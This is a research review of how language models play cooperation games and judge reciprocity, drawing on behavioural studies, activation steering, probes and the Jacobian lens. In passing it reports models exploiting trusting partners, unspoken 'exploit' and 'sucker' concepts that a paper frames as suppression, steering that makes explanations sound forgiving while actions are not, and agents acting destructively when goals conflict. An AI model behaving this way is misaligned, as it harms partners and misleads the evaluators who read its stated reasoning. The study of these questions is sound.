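All five models changed their play by more than chance would explain, though not all in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary numbers. GPT also became more cooperative as the numbers grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The biggest shifts came at or below the original scale, where the prompt contained unfamiliar decimals. A player who understood the game, or merely recognised it, should have played the same way throughout, so the results are evidence against both explanations.

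Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but then set the goal of maximising a reward, so differences between languages may come from the translation.

Han and colleagues also told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen did so at every scale, by as much as 91 points. This reversal suggests that something in the prompt misled the models. One possibility, which the study doesn't test, is that they took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, which in the traditional story means betraying the other prisoner.

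The same data raise a problem for measuring reciprocity, because in all five models the tendency to repeat their own last move was stronger than the effect of their partner's last move. That effect was positive in four models and negative in Qwen. Part of the tendency to repeat is probably an artefact, since the figures pool players told to be cooperative with players told to be selfish, and a player's last move is a clue to which instruction it received.

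Still, a model that tends to repeat its own moves can look reciprocal against a tit-for-tat partner even if it isn't responding to that partner, because the partner's last move copies the model's move from the round before. This could inflate the p − q figures in Affonso's data, which include games against tit-for-tat. The drop after betrayal in *SODE* is less vulnerable to this problem, because the rounds compared all follow the model's own cooperation and differ only in what the partner did.

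## What can be seen inside a model while it plays?

Researchers often can't tell from a record of moves whether a model was responding to its partner or just repeating its own last move. If they run the model on their own computers, they can also interrupt its reasoning to question it, read its activations, and change those activations to see whether its play changes. Outsiders can only do this with models whose developers publish the weights, so the evidence comes from models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, not from GPT-6 or the Claude 5 series.

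### Questioning a model partway through its reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger version of the DeepSeek model in Jung and colleagues' tests. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against five fixed programs: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, and a random player that cooperated half the time. It played 50 30-round games against each program.

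The prompt contained the last ten rounds, a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, and an instruction to choose the action that best served the model's long-run interest. It used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", but didn't include the game's name or a description of the opponent's strategy.

Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning, often in dozens of sentences. The researchers cut this text off after each sentence in turn and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types is your opponent, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The first question measures what they call the model's belief about its opponent, and the second measures its intended action.

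In round 14 of one game against the "always cooperate" strategy, for example, the model spent ten sentences repeating the prompt, and its answers were uninformative. The probability of "always cooperates" began to rise at the eleventh sentence, where the model noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. It then fluctuated as the model reread the history, and settled around the 34th sentence. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

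To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They counted two sentences as linked if deleting the first had at least eight times the average effect for sentences that far apart. In the round 14 example, deleting the eleventh sentence changed the later sentences in which the model worked out who it was playing. So at least some of the written reasoning affects what comes next, rather than just justifying a choice the model has already made.

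The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. Its answer about the opponent settled at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against always defect, 40% against always cooperate and 88% against tit-for-tat, while its choice of move settled only at about 98%. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the other way around. This timing doesn't prove that the belief caused the move. The question about the opponent also listed five strategies to choose from, so the answers may look more definite than anything the model had worked out for itself.

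### How reasoning led the model away from tit-for-tat

Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the model's answers before it had reasoned at all with its answers at the end.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Chance of best move, before | Chance of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
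| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |

Reasoning seems to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but defecting every time scores highest against always cooperate, always defect and the random player, and also against grim trigger once the model has defected against it. Converted into the chance of cooperating, the figures before reasoning were between 66% and 73% against always cooperate, always defect, the random player and tit-for-tat. The model evidently cooperated about two-thirds of the time by default, whoever it was playing. After reasoning, the chance was 6% against always defect, 13% against the random player, 17% against always cooperate and 35% against tit-for-tat.

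Reasoning mostly made the model defect more, and tit-for-tat is the opponent against which that is a mistake. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation is the best plan against it, but only narrowly.

The model's trouble came partly from misidentifying its opponent. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, nothing in the prompt distinguishes tit-for-tat from a player who always defects. The model increasingly identified its opponent as the latter, and its chance of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

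The model could have found out whether its opponent always defects or plays tit-for-tat by cooperating for a round or two. Against an opponent that always defects, it would have lost one point a round by doing this. Against tit-for-tat, going back to cooperation earns 7 points on average from that moment, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the right answer had appeared earlier in the round. In round 10 of one game, the model was nearly certain from about the 50th sentence that it was playing tit-for-tat. At the 67th sentence it returned to one of its earlier defections ("But in Round 3, I Defected again"), and within eight more sentences the correct belief was gone.

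The 94.6% figure is weak evidence of a problem. The model picked tit-for-tat about half the time before it had done any reasoning, and its answers could vary widely afterwards, so most traces would reach the right answer at some point. The model also expressed confusion less often as the games went on, whether or not it was right, which is a stronger sign of a problem.

Misidentification can't be the whole explanation, either. The model had the right identification at the end of 51% of tit-for-tat rounds, but its average chance of cooperating was only 35%. Even if it had never cooperated in the rounds it got wrong, it must have leaned towards defection in many of the rounds it got right.

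The study counts defecting against an unconditional cooperator as optimal. Defecting does earn the most points, but it violates the norm of reciprocity because it answers help with harm. In one game, the model cooperated with this opponent for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23. Across the 50 games, its chance of defecting against this opponent rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten.

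The more confident the model was that its partner would never retaliate, the more it exploited that partner. The prompt had told the model to pursue its own interest, so it may have learned the norm despite exploiting its partner, but if so, the norm did little to restrain it.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

A model may also process ideas that never appear in its written reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for such ideas using the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026.

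A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 48 in this case. Each layer produces activations, but the model uses only those of the last layer to score possible next tokens. An older method, the logit lens, takes activations from an earlier layer and scores tokens as if they had come from the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this method assumes a concept is represented by the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. This is a poor assumption for early layers.

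The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. For a given layer, researchers calculate how a tiny change in its activations would change the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many prompts and positions, which gives a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂(last-layer activations at position t′) / ∂(this layer's activations at position t), for t′ ≥ t

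Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their effect on the last layer. The model's normal output step then turns the estimate into a ranked list of tokens. These are roughly the words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

In the most striking example, from round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the lens picked up "exploit", "exploiting" and "exploitation" about 3% of the way through the reasoning, while the model was still going over the history. The model didn't write "exploit" until 605 tokens later. It had briefly considered that the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, but it focused on the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and defected. At other points the lens returned the Chinese words for "retaliate" and "aversion", although the model was reasoning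 in English.

For all 250 games, the researchers recorded the lens's top 20 tokens at every position and grouped the most frequent ones into seven families. They then counted how often a family appeared in the lens during a round without the model ever writing any of that family's words.

| Word family | Examples | Rounds in which the lens found it but the model never wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | mirror, mutual, tit, forgive | 2.4% |
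| Risk | betray, gamble, risky | 46.8% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Self as victim | sucker, vulnerable, naive | 96.9% |

The model almost always discussed reciprocity openly but rarely wrote words like "sucker" or "vulnerable". The paper calls the last column a "suppression rate", which overstates the evidence because it suggests the model was hiding something. With 20 candidates at every position in a long piece of reasoning, a word has many chances to make the list without ever being the most likely choice.

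The lens also has technical limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that it works on single tokens, although many concepts take several. The survey also notes that the lens's output is noisy in early layers and uninformative in the last ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens worked best from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. If the same range holds for this DeepSeek model, readings are reliable from about layer 18 to layer 44, and the paper's examples from layer 8 are less trustworthy.

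These words only loosely track how the partner behaves. Punishment words appeared in 74% of the reasoning segments against the random player, about 70% against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, 59% against always cooperate and 56% against always defect. If they reflected mistreatment, they should have been most common against always defect, but they were least common there. The order fits uncertainty about the opponent's next move better. "Exploit" is also ambiguous, since it was common against always cooperate, the opponent that the model itself was exploiting.

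Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't alter any of these activations. They suggest removing a word family when the model settles on a belief, to see whether the belief then changes. Until someone does this, the unspoken words may turn out to accompany the decision without causing it.

### Making a model more altruistic

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did alter activations. They worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and built steering vectors for several traits. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer, that researchers add to the activations while the model is writing. For altruism, they built it like this:

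1. They described the trait in a sentence, as helping others, often at a cost, without expecting anything back.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.
3. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged selflessness and five that encouraged self-interest, which made 500 answers.
4. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the selfless answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.
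5. They averaged the model's activations over each answer, subtracted the selfish average from the selfless one in every pair, and took the mean of these differences.

To steer the model, they added the vector x to its activations at layer 20, multiplied by a strength β:

new activations = old activations + βx

A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative β away from it. When β was above about 3 or below about −3, the answers became less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese.

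In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at β = 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer at β = 3 and almost never without steering, while "utility" was most common at β = −3.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but its offers rose again with stronger negative steering. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, offer another explanation: positive steering amplifies an already active process, whereas negative steering can only suppress it. Their own results don't fit this explanation very well. When they steered Llama-3-8B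 in the prisoner's dilemma, steering at −5 cut its chance of cooperating from 39% to under 1%, while +5 raised it only to 51%.

A separate team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), also found strong effects in both directions in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any given moment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish", and found the features that differed most consistently between the two. Then they put some of those features' values from one condition into the other. Under the generous prompt, using the selfish values for features associated with multi-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of other candidate features.

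They also built a steering vector from the Dictator Game and tried it in other games. In the Trust Game, a player decides how much to invest with a partner who may return some of the proceeds. Llama invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. The vector barely changed its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model write different numbers.

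This is good evidence that something resembling generosity exists inside the model and affects what it does. But a model can become more generous without becoming more reciprocal, because one that is kinder to everyone cooperates more after both good and bad treatment.

One of Zhang and colleagues' results comes closer. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The "generous" vector raised the smallest offer the model would accept. Rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer at the model's own expense, so the vector may have more to do with fair division than with kindness. It could also just pull the model towards half whenever a prompt asks it to divide money. The puzzles can't rule that out because they don't involve dividing anything.

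### Forgiving words and unforgiving acts

Sun and Zhang used the same method to build a forgiveness vector. They described the trait as giving second chances and being willing to restore broken trust. They tested the vector on eight short scenarios, most of which involved a partner with a bad record. In one, the partner had cooperated for three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then defected. In others, the partner had kept all the money in an earlier Trust Game, with or without apologizing.

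Positive steering raised GPT-4.1-mini's forgiveness ratings in every game. But as the steering got stronger, the model's decisions became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a game about paying to punish someone, and in one about choosing a partner.

The Trust Game answers suggest how this happened. Without steering, the model tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing. With strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended starting with a small sum, around $30, as a measured sign of trust. The judge rated this language highly forgiving, but the partner received less money.

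Some of these cases are debatable, because a person can forgive someone and still be careful about lending them money. In the partner-choice game, one candidate had returned a fair share in eight of ten past games and the other in two of ten. Avoiding the second could be prudence, especially since neither had wronged the model. The punishment game is harder to explain this way. The partner had taken $15 more than its share, and the model could pay $5 to make it lose $15. A more forgiving player should do this less often, but the steered model did it more often.

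The way Sun and Zhang built the vector may be partly responsible. They used answers in which the model talked about forgiveness, under instructions such as to "emphasize forgiveness and second chances". The model never had to forgive anyone in a game, so the vector could easily have captured a style of speech. However, the altruism vector was built the same way, and it did change how much money the model gave. Even then, steering affected what the model said more than what it did. In a game where the model had cost its partner $100, steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the compensation the model offered by only half.

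An evaluator who read only the model's explanations would have scored the forgiveness vector as a success, which is a practical risk for anyone trying to make models cooperate better. The study is small, with one model and scenarios that each called for a single decision rather than play over many rounds. GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers used to build the vectors, rated the results and extracted the tested model's decisions from its text. Human judges might have disagreed with its ratings, but they are less likely to have read the dollar amounts differently.

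### What does a direction stand for?

Researchers name a vector or feature after the text that activates it, and the name can be misleading. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered individual features in small models during a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves were "green" and "blue". He gave the model each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds and measured its chance of defecting in the fourth.

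In Gemma-2B, the chance of defecting was 22% when a feature that responds to mentions of sacrifice was added and 69% when it was subtracted. In Llama 3 8B, a feature for good and bad faith moved the chance of defecting between 47% and 75%. A feature for trust had almost no effect (47% and 50%) and wasn't active on the game prompt, though it seems the obvious candidate. A feature for "environment" also changed how often the models defected.

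Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in Gemma-2B alone, so a few with suitable names would probably have shown large effects by chance. He also reported averages over all 64 histories, which measure how much a feature changes cooperation overall but don't show whether it changes the response to a betrayal.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that they could use to move the model's chance of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5% while its writing stayed fluent. They did this by fixing the direction's value at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. They then repeated the search with three new sets of prompts. The three resulting directions were nearly identical to one another but almost unrelated to the original, and fixing the new direction's value had very little effect. The standard method can therefore reliably produce a "cooperation direction" that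 isn't the one controlling the choice.

The process that favours cooperation also depended on what the moves were called. The internal signal for cooperation surged in the later layers when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when they were called "Circle" and "Square". Three larger models that had cooperated in every round of the standard game did so in only 36 to 52% of rounds with the new labels. In these models, what looks like a cooperative disposition may be a response to the word "cooperate". The DeepSeek prompts in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study also used "Cooperate" and "Defect", so some of what the lens detected could depend on those words too.

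These problems also occur outside games. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that the effects of steering vary widely between behaviours and are often unreliable or even the opposite of what researchers intended.

### Knowing the partner and acting on it

Reciprocity requires a player's actions to depend on its view of its partner. Sun and Zhang found signs that a model represents its view of a partner separately from its own tendencies. They also built vectors for *expecting others* to be altruistic or forgiving, and these changed the model's predictions about a partner more than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did. They didn't test whether a model that expected more kindness would also act more kindly.

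*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested something close to this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each model played repeated games with random payoffs against an opponent that chose between two moves, A and B, with fixed probabilities the model had to infer. The model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's probabilities from a weighted sum of the model's activations just before it answered. They also asked the model for its own estimate.

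The probe was more accurate than the model's stated estimate. But a similar formula did almost as well working directly from the list of past moves, so this "belief" may be little more than a count. On harder questions, such as which of two described types the opponent belonged to, the formula working from past moves did little better than guessing, so the activations must contain something the model had worked out.

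The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play got only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible result. One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models usually chose the best move when it was labeled A, but did so much less reliably when it was labeled B.

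Sobotka and colleagues then used the probe's weights as a steering vector, to make the model behave as if its opponent had a different strategy. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, this moved the model's choices closer to how it played when the opponent really did have that strategy. So the internal estimate affects the model's moves, but not strongly. Stating the estimate in the prompt had a larger effect on the model's choices but didn't consistently raise its earnings.

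The opponents in these games never reacted to the model, so there was nothing to reciprocate. But a reciprocating player would also need to use the opponent's past moves, and not all of these were easy to recover from Llama's activations. In round 15, the probe could easily recover the opponent's first and most recent moves, but the middle moves were the hardest to recover. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and near the end of the game and cheating in the middle.

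Newer models may play more consistently with their beliefs. In GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations outsiders can't read, the gap between beliefs and play almost disappeared in games with two moves, but it returned when the researchers added a third move.

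## Do models judge others by a norm of reciprocity?

Indirect reciprocity depends on people judging interactions they aren't involved in, for example when they think less of a colleague who never returns other people's favours.

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. A donor can pay a cost, c, to give a recipient a larger benefit, b. The recipient makes no choice, and the two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay or retaliate. The donor can gain from helping only by earning a reputation that leads other people to help the donor later.

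Real people do respond to reputations in this game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Swiss students, playing under pseudonyms, could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Donors could see all of the recipient's earlier decisions and were more likely to help recipients who had helped others.

### Two ways to judge a refusal

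A social norm in these models has two parts, as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains. An action rule tells people how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule turns what they do into a new reputation. The simplest assessment rules fit in a table with four rows:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
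|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, a person's reputation depends only on their actions, while stern judging also takes the recipient's reputation into account. Stern judging emerged from a simulation in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), where 64 tribes each had their own norm and the losers of conflicts between tribes moved towards the winners' norms. It is called stern because punishment is certain, but anyone can regain a good reputation with a single correct move.

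Suppose Bob never helps anyone, and Ann, who has always helped, refuses to help him. She keeps her good reputation under stern judging. But she loses it under image scoring, so the next donor refuses to help her and loses their good reputation too.

With occasional mistakes, this does a lot of damage. Imagine a population in which everyone helps only people in good standing and all share the same records, but 1% of attempts to help fail and 1% of reputations are wrong. Let g be the share of people in good standing. A donor who meets a good recipient tries to help, and ends up with a good reputation about 98% of the time. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses, which leads to a good reputation 1% of the time under image scoring (by mistake) and 99% of the time under stern judging. Once reputations settle down:

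- Image scoring: g = 0.98g + 0.01(1 − g), so g is about 0.33.
- Stern judging: g = 0.98g + 0.99(1 − g), so g is about 0.98.

Under image scoring, two-thirds of these people have a bad reputation, although every one of them is trying to reward helpers and punish defectors.

People don't seem to follow either norm exactly. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports a survey in which 600 people in Japan rated donors in three scenarios, such as a restaurant worker who refuses to cover a lazy colleague's night shift. Participants mostly approved of helping a bad recipient, but they rated refusing one as neither good nor bad. Ratings of refusal clustered in the middle, so the neutral result wasn't just an average of people who disagreed.

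### Which norms the models used

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as observers. Each prompt described two named people, a donor and a recipient, gave the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient ("good" or "bad"), and reported whether the donor helped. The model then had to judge the donor as "good" or "bad".

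By combining five phrasings, 16 names from four regions of the world and a range of situations, the researchers produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each row of the norm table. The share of "good" answers in each row is the model's norm. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
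| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |

Almost all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everything. The models differed in how they judged people's treatment of bad recipients. Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were close to image scoring, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were closer to simple standing, which excuses a refusal to help a bad person but doesn't require one. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Within most families, the later and larger models gave more weight to the recipient's reputation.

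The difference between the two "refused" columns shows how much a recipient's bad record excuses a refusal. It was 80 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 49 for GPT-4o and 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of these models therefore judge by something like reciprocity, but few object when someone rewards a defector.

A figure near 50%, such as Grok 2's 51%, reflects differences between prompts rather than random choice, because Pires and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. The situation mattered most. Across all the models, approval of refusing a bad person was almost 40% lower when the prompt described a concrete request and spelled out the costs and benefits, as when the recipient needed money to eat, than when the request was vague. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted approval by up to almost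 10%. The models judged a woman who refused a man more leniently than a man who refused a woman.

The forced choice may also hide some human-like judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to answer, mostly when the donor had refused to help. Claude's stated reason was that it had too little information. The researchers excluded these responses as invalid, but declining to judge a refusal is close to what Yamamoto and colleagues' participants did when the recipient was bad.

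### What these norms would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people who all adopt one model's judgements. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people in good standing. They tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. The researchers measured how often donors help in the long run when the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up.

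When everyone shares the same reputations, donors help about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Simple standing does worse than stern judging because people who help everyone keep a perfect reputation under it, and as they become more common, defectors can exploit them. Most of the tested models had norms between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B's norm came near the maximum. GPT-4o's norm led to little cooperation because it excuses a fifth of refusals to help *good* people.

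The ranking changes when people form their own opinions and don't share them. If you think Bob is good and I think he's bad, then under stern judging we will disagree about Ann whether she helps him or not, and later about anyone who deals with Ann. Reputations soon carry little information, and cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm falls almost to zero. Image scoring avoids this because Bob's reputation has no effect on Ann's, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's simpler norm maintains moderate cooperation. Neither model's norm is better in general, so a developer would need to know how reputations spread before choosing between them.

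The simulation assumes that everybody consults the same model and fully accepts its verdict. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about whether people would follow a model's advice on such questions. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing norms, but they don't predict how chatbots will affect human cooperation.

### Telling a model how to judge

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's norm, though not always in a helpful direction. Pires and colleagues tried four such sentences on four models. One told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping people with bad reputations then rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. The other three models also moved towards image scoring or stayed close to it. But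 image scoring supports much less cooperation than stern judging when reputations are public. The models seem to have treated "maximise cooperation" as an instruction to approve of cooperation, without accounting for the effects of their approval.

Other instructions had different effects on different models. When the models were asked what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 approved of refusing to help bad people 84% of the time, up from 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping good people only 43% of the time, down from 85%. Llama's approval of helping good people was just 2% when it was asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgments barely changed under any of the four instructions.

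Newer models also needed prompting to approve of punishment. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person game, where each player either contributes to a shared pot or keeps their money. The researchers labelled the two actions X and Y and asked each question 50 times. By default, both models' judgments were close to those of image scoring. When the researchers added background on which norms sustain cooperation, the models were more likely to approve of withholding money from two bad partners, but they usually still disapproved when only one partner was bad.

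Wei and colleagues describe the language models as overly forgiving because, in their mathematical model, the most robust norms require good players to stop contributing as soon as one partner is bad. That rule seems harsh, since withholding the money also hurts the innocent third player. A person might reasonably object to it and still believe in reciprocity.

### Passing strategies between generations

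How models judge others matters less if they don't act on those judgements when they have something to lose. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o play as donors themselves. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each population had 12 copies of one model. They started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, in which a donor could give any share of its resources to a recipient, which received double that amount. No pair met twice. The donor could see what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what share its partner in that turn had given the time before, and so on for up to three steps. This history was enough to show whether a player had been stingy with a generous player or a stingy one.

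After the game, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. Each agent had written its strategy in one sentence. The newcomers received only the survivors' sentences and scores from the previous generation, and were told to modify this advice into their own strategies. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers ran the experiment five times with each model.

Average resources grew across the generations with Claude, showed no reliable trend with Gemini, and fell with GPT-4o. In a shorter version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) chart individual runs on scales of up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Doubled gifts compound over 12 rounds, so moderate differences in generosity produce very large differences in wealth.

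One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opened by giving 62% of its resources, up from 40% in a first-generation example. It then gave up to 89% to generous recipients and much less to anyone who had given under 24%, though even a recipient who had given nothing got about a quarter. This strategy is recognisably reciprocal, but quite forgiving. A tenth-generation GPT-4o strategy also responded to others' behaviour, but it opened at 6% and never gave more than 42%.

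Cooperation rose sharply in only three of Claude's five runs, so its success was less reliable than it appears from the average. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50 to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

It also isn't clear that selection drove the growth. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may rewrite any advice to be more generous, whichever agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and deals with it in a different experiment by adding a comparison group without selection.

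In another version, donors could spend resources to punish a recipient, who lost twice as much. Claude's average resources rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.3% of encounters, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude, and this destroyed a lot of Gemini's wealth. Claude agents punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so the punishments themselves can't explain Claude's improvement. The threat of punishment may have kept agents generous, or the improvement may be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied so much.

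### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record of other agents' behaviour. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record with gossip. After each donation or refusal, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors read the accumulated messages, along with their own past experiences, before deciding whether to help. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff.

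In theory, self-interested players should always defect if the game has a known last round, or if nobody can find out what they did. In an endless game with gossip, cooperation can be stable as long as players care enough about the future, which means that a payoff one round later must be worth at least c/b as much as a payoff now. (Universal defection is stable too, so gossip guarantees nothing.) The table shows how often donors helped in the game that the prompt described as endless:

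| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, most of which did not cooperate at all without it. Each result is an average of only five runs, and results for Qwen, Gemini and Kimi varied widely between runs. The reported scores also imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, so the "endless" games were short.

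Zhu and colleagues count the last four models in the table as reasoning models, although the names of Kimi and Qwen indicate that they are instruction-tuned. With gossip, these four as a group cooperated about as much as the other four. But when the prompt specified the last round, they mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept cooperating. They also cooperated less when future payoffs counted for less. So the apparent indirect reciprocity in these models is largely a calculation that a good reputation will benefit them later.

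Gossip was fairly robust to abuse. When the researchers added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as gossip about it spread. The researchers also tried a pair of defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when the written messages were replaced with a 1 or 0 and the agents weren't told which number meant "good". Even when they were told, several models did worse than with written messages.

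The models generally praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, the reasoning group mostly criticised the refusal, while the chat models mostly commented neutrally. But Zhu and colleagues' breakdown of tones doesn't separate refusals to good recipients from refusals to known defectors, so it can't distinguish image scoring from stern judging. The set-up also puts stern judges at a disadvantage, because when Ann refuses to help Bob, Bob is the one who tells everyone.

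### From judging to acting

How a model judges others seems to be a poor guide to how it behaves in games. GPT-4o approved of helping in almost every case that Pires and colleagues gave it, but its agents became steadily less willing to give in Vallinder and Hughes's game. Llama 3.3 70B was the strictest judge of the 21 models, but in Affonso's repeated games it cooperated slightly more after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. These comparisons are rough, because the games, prompts and sometimes model versions differ. They fit a wider pattern that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, in which models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict.

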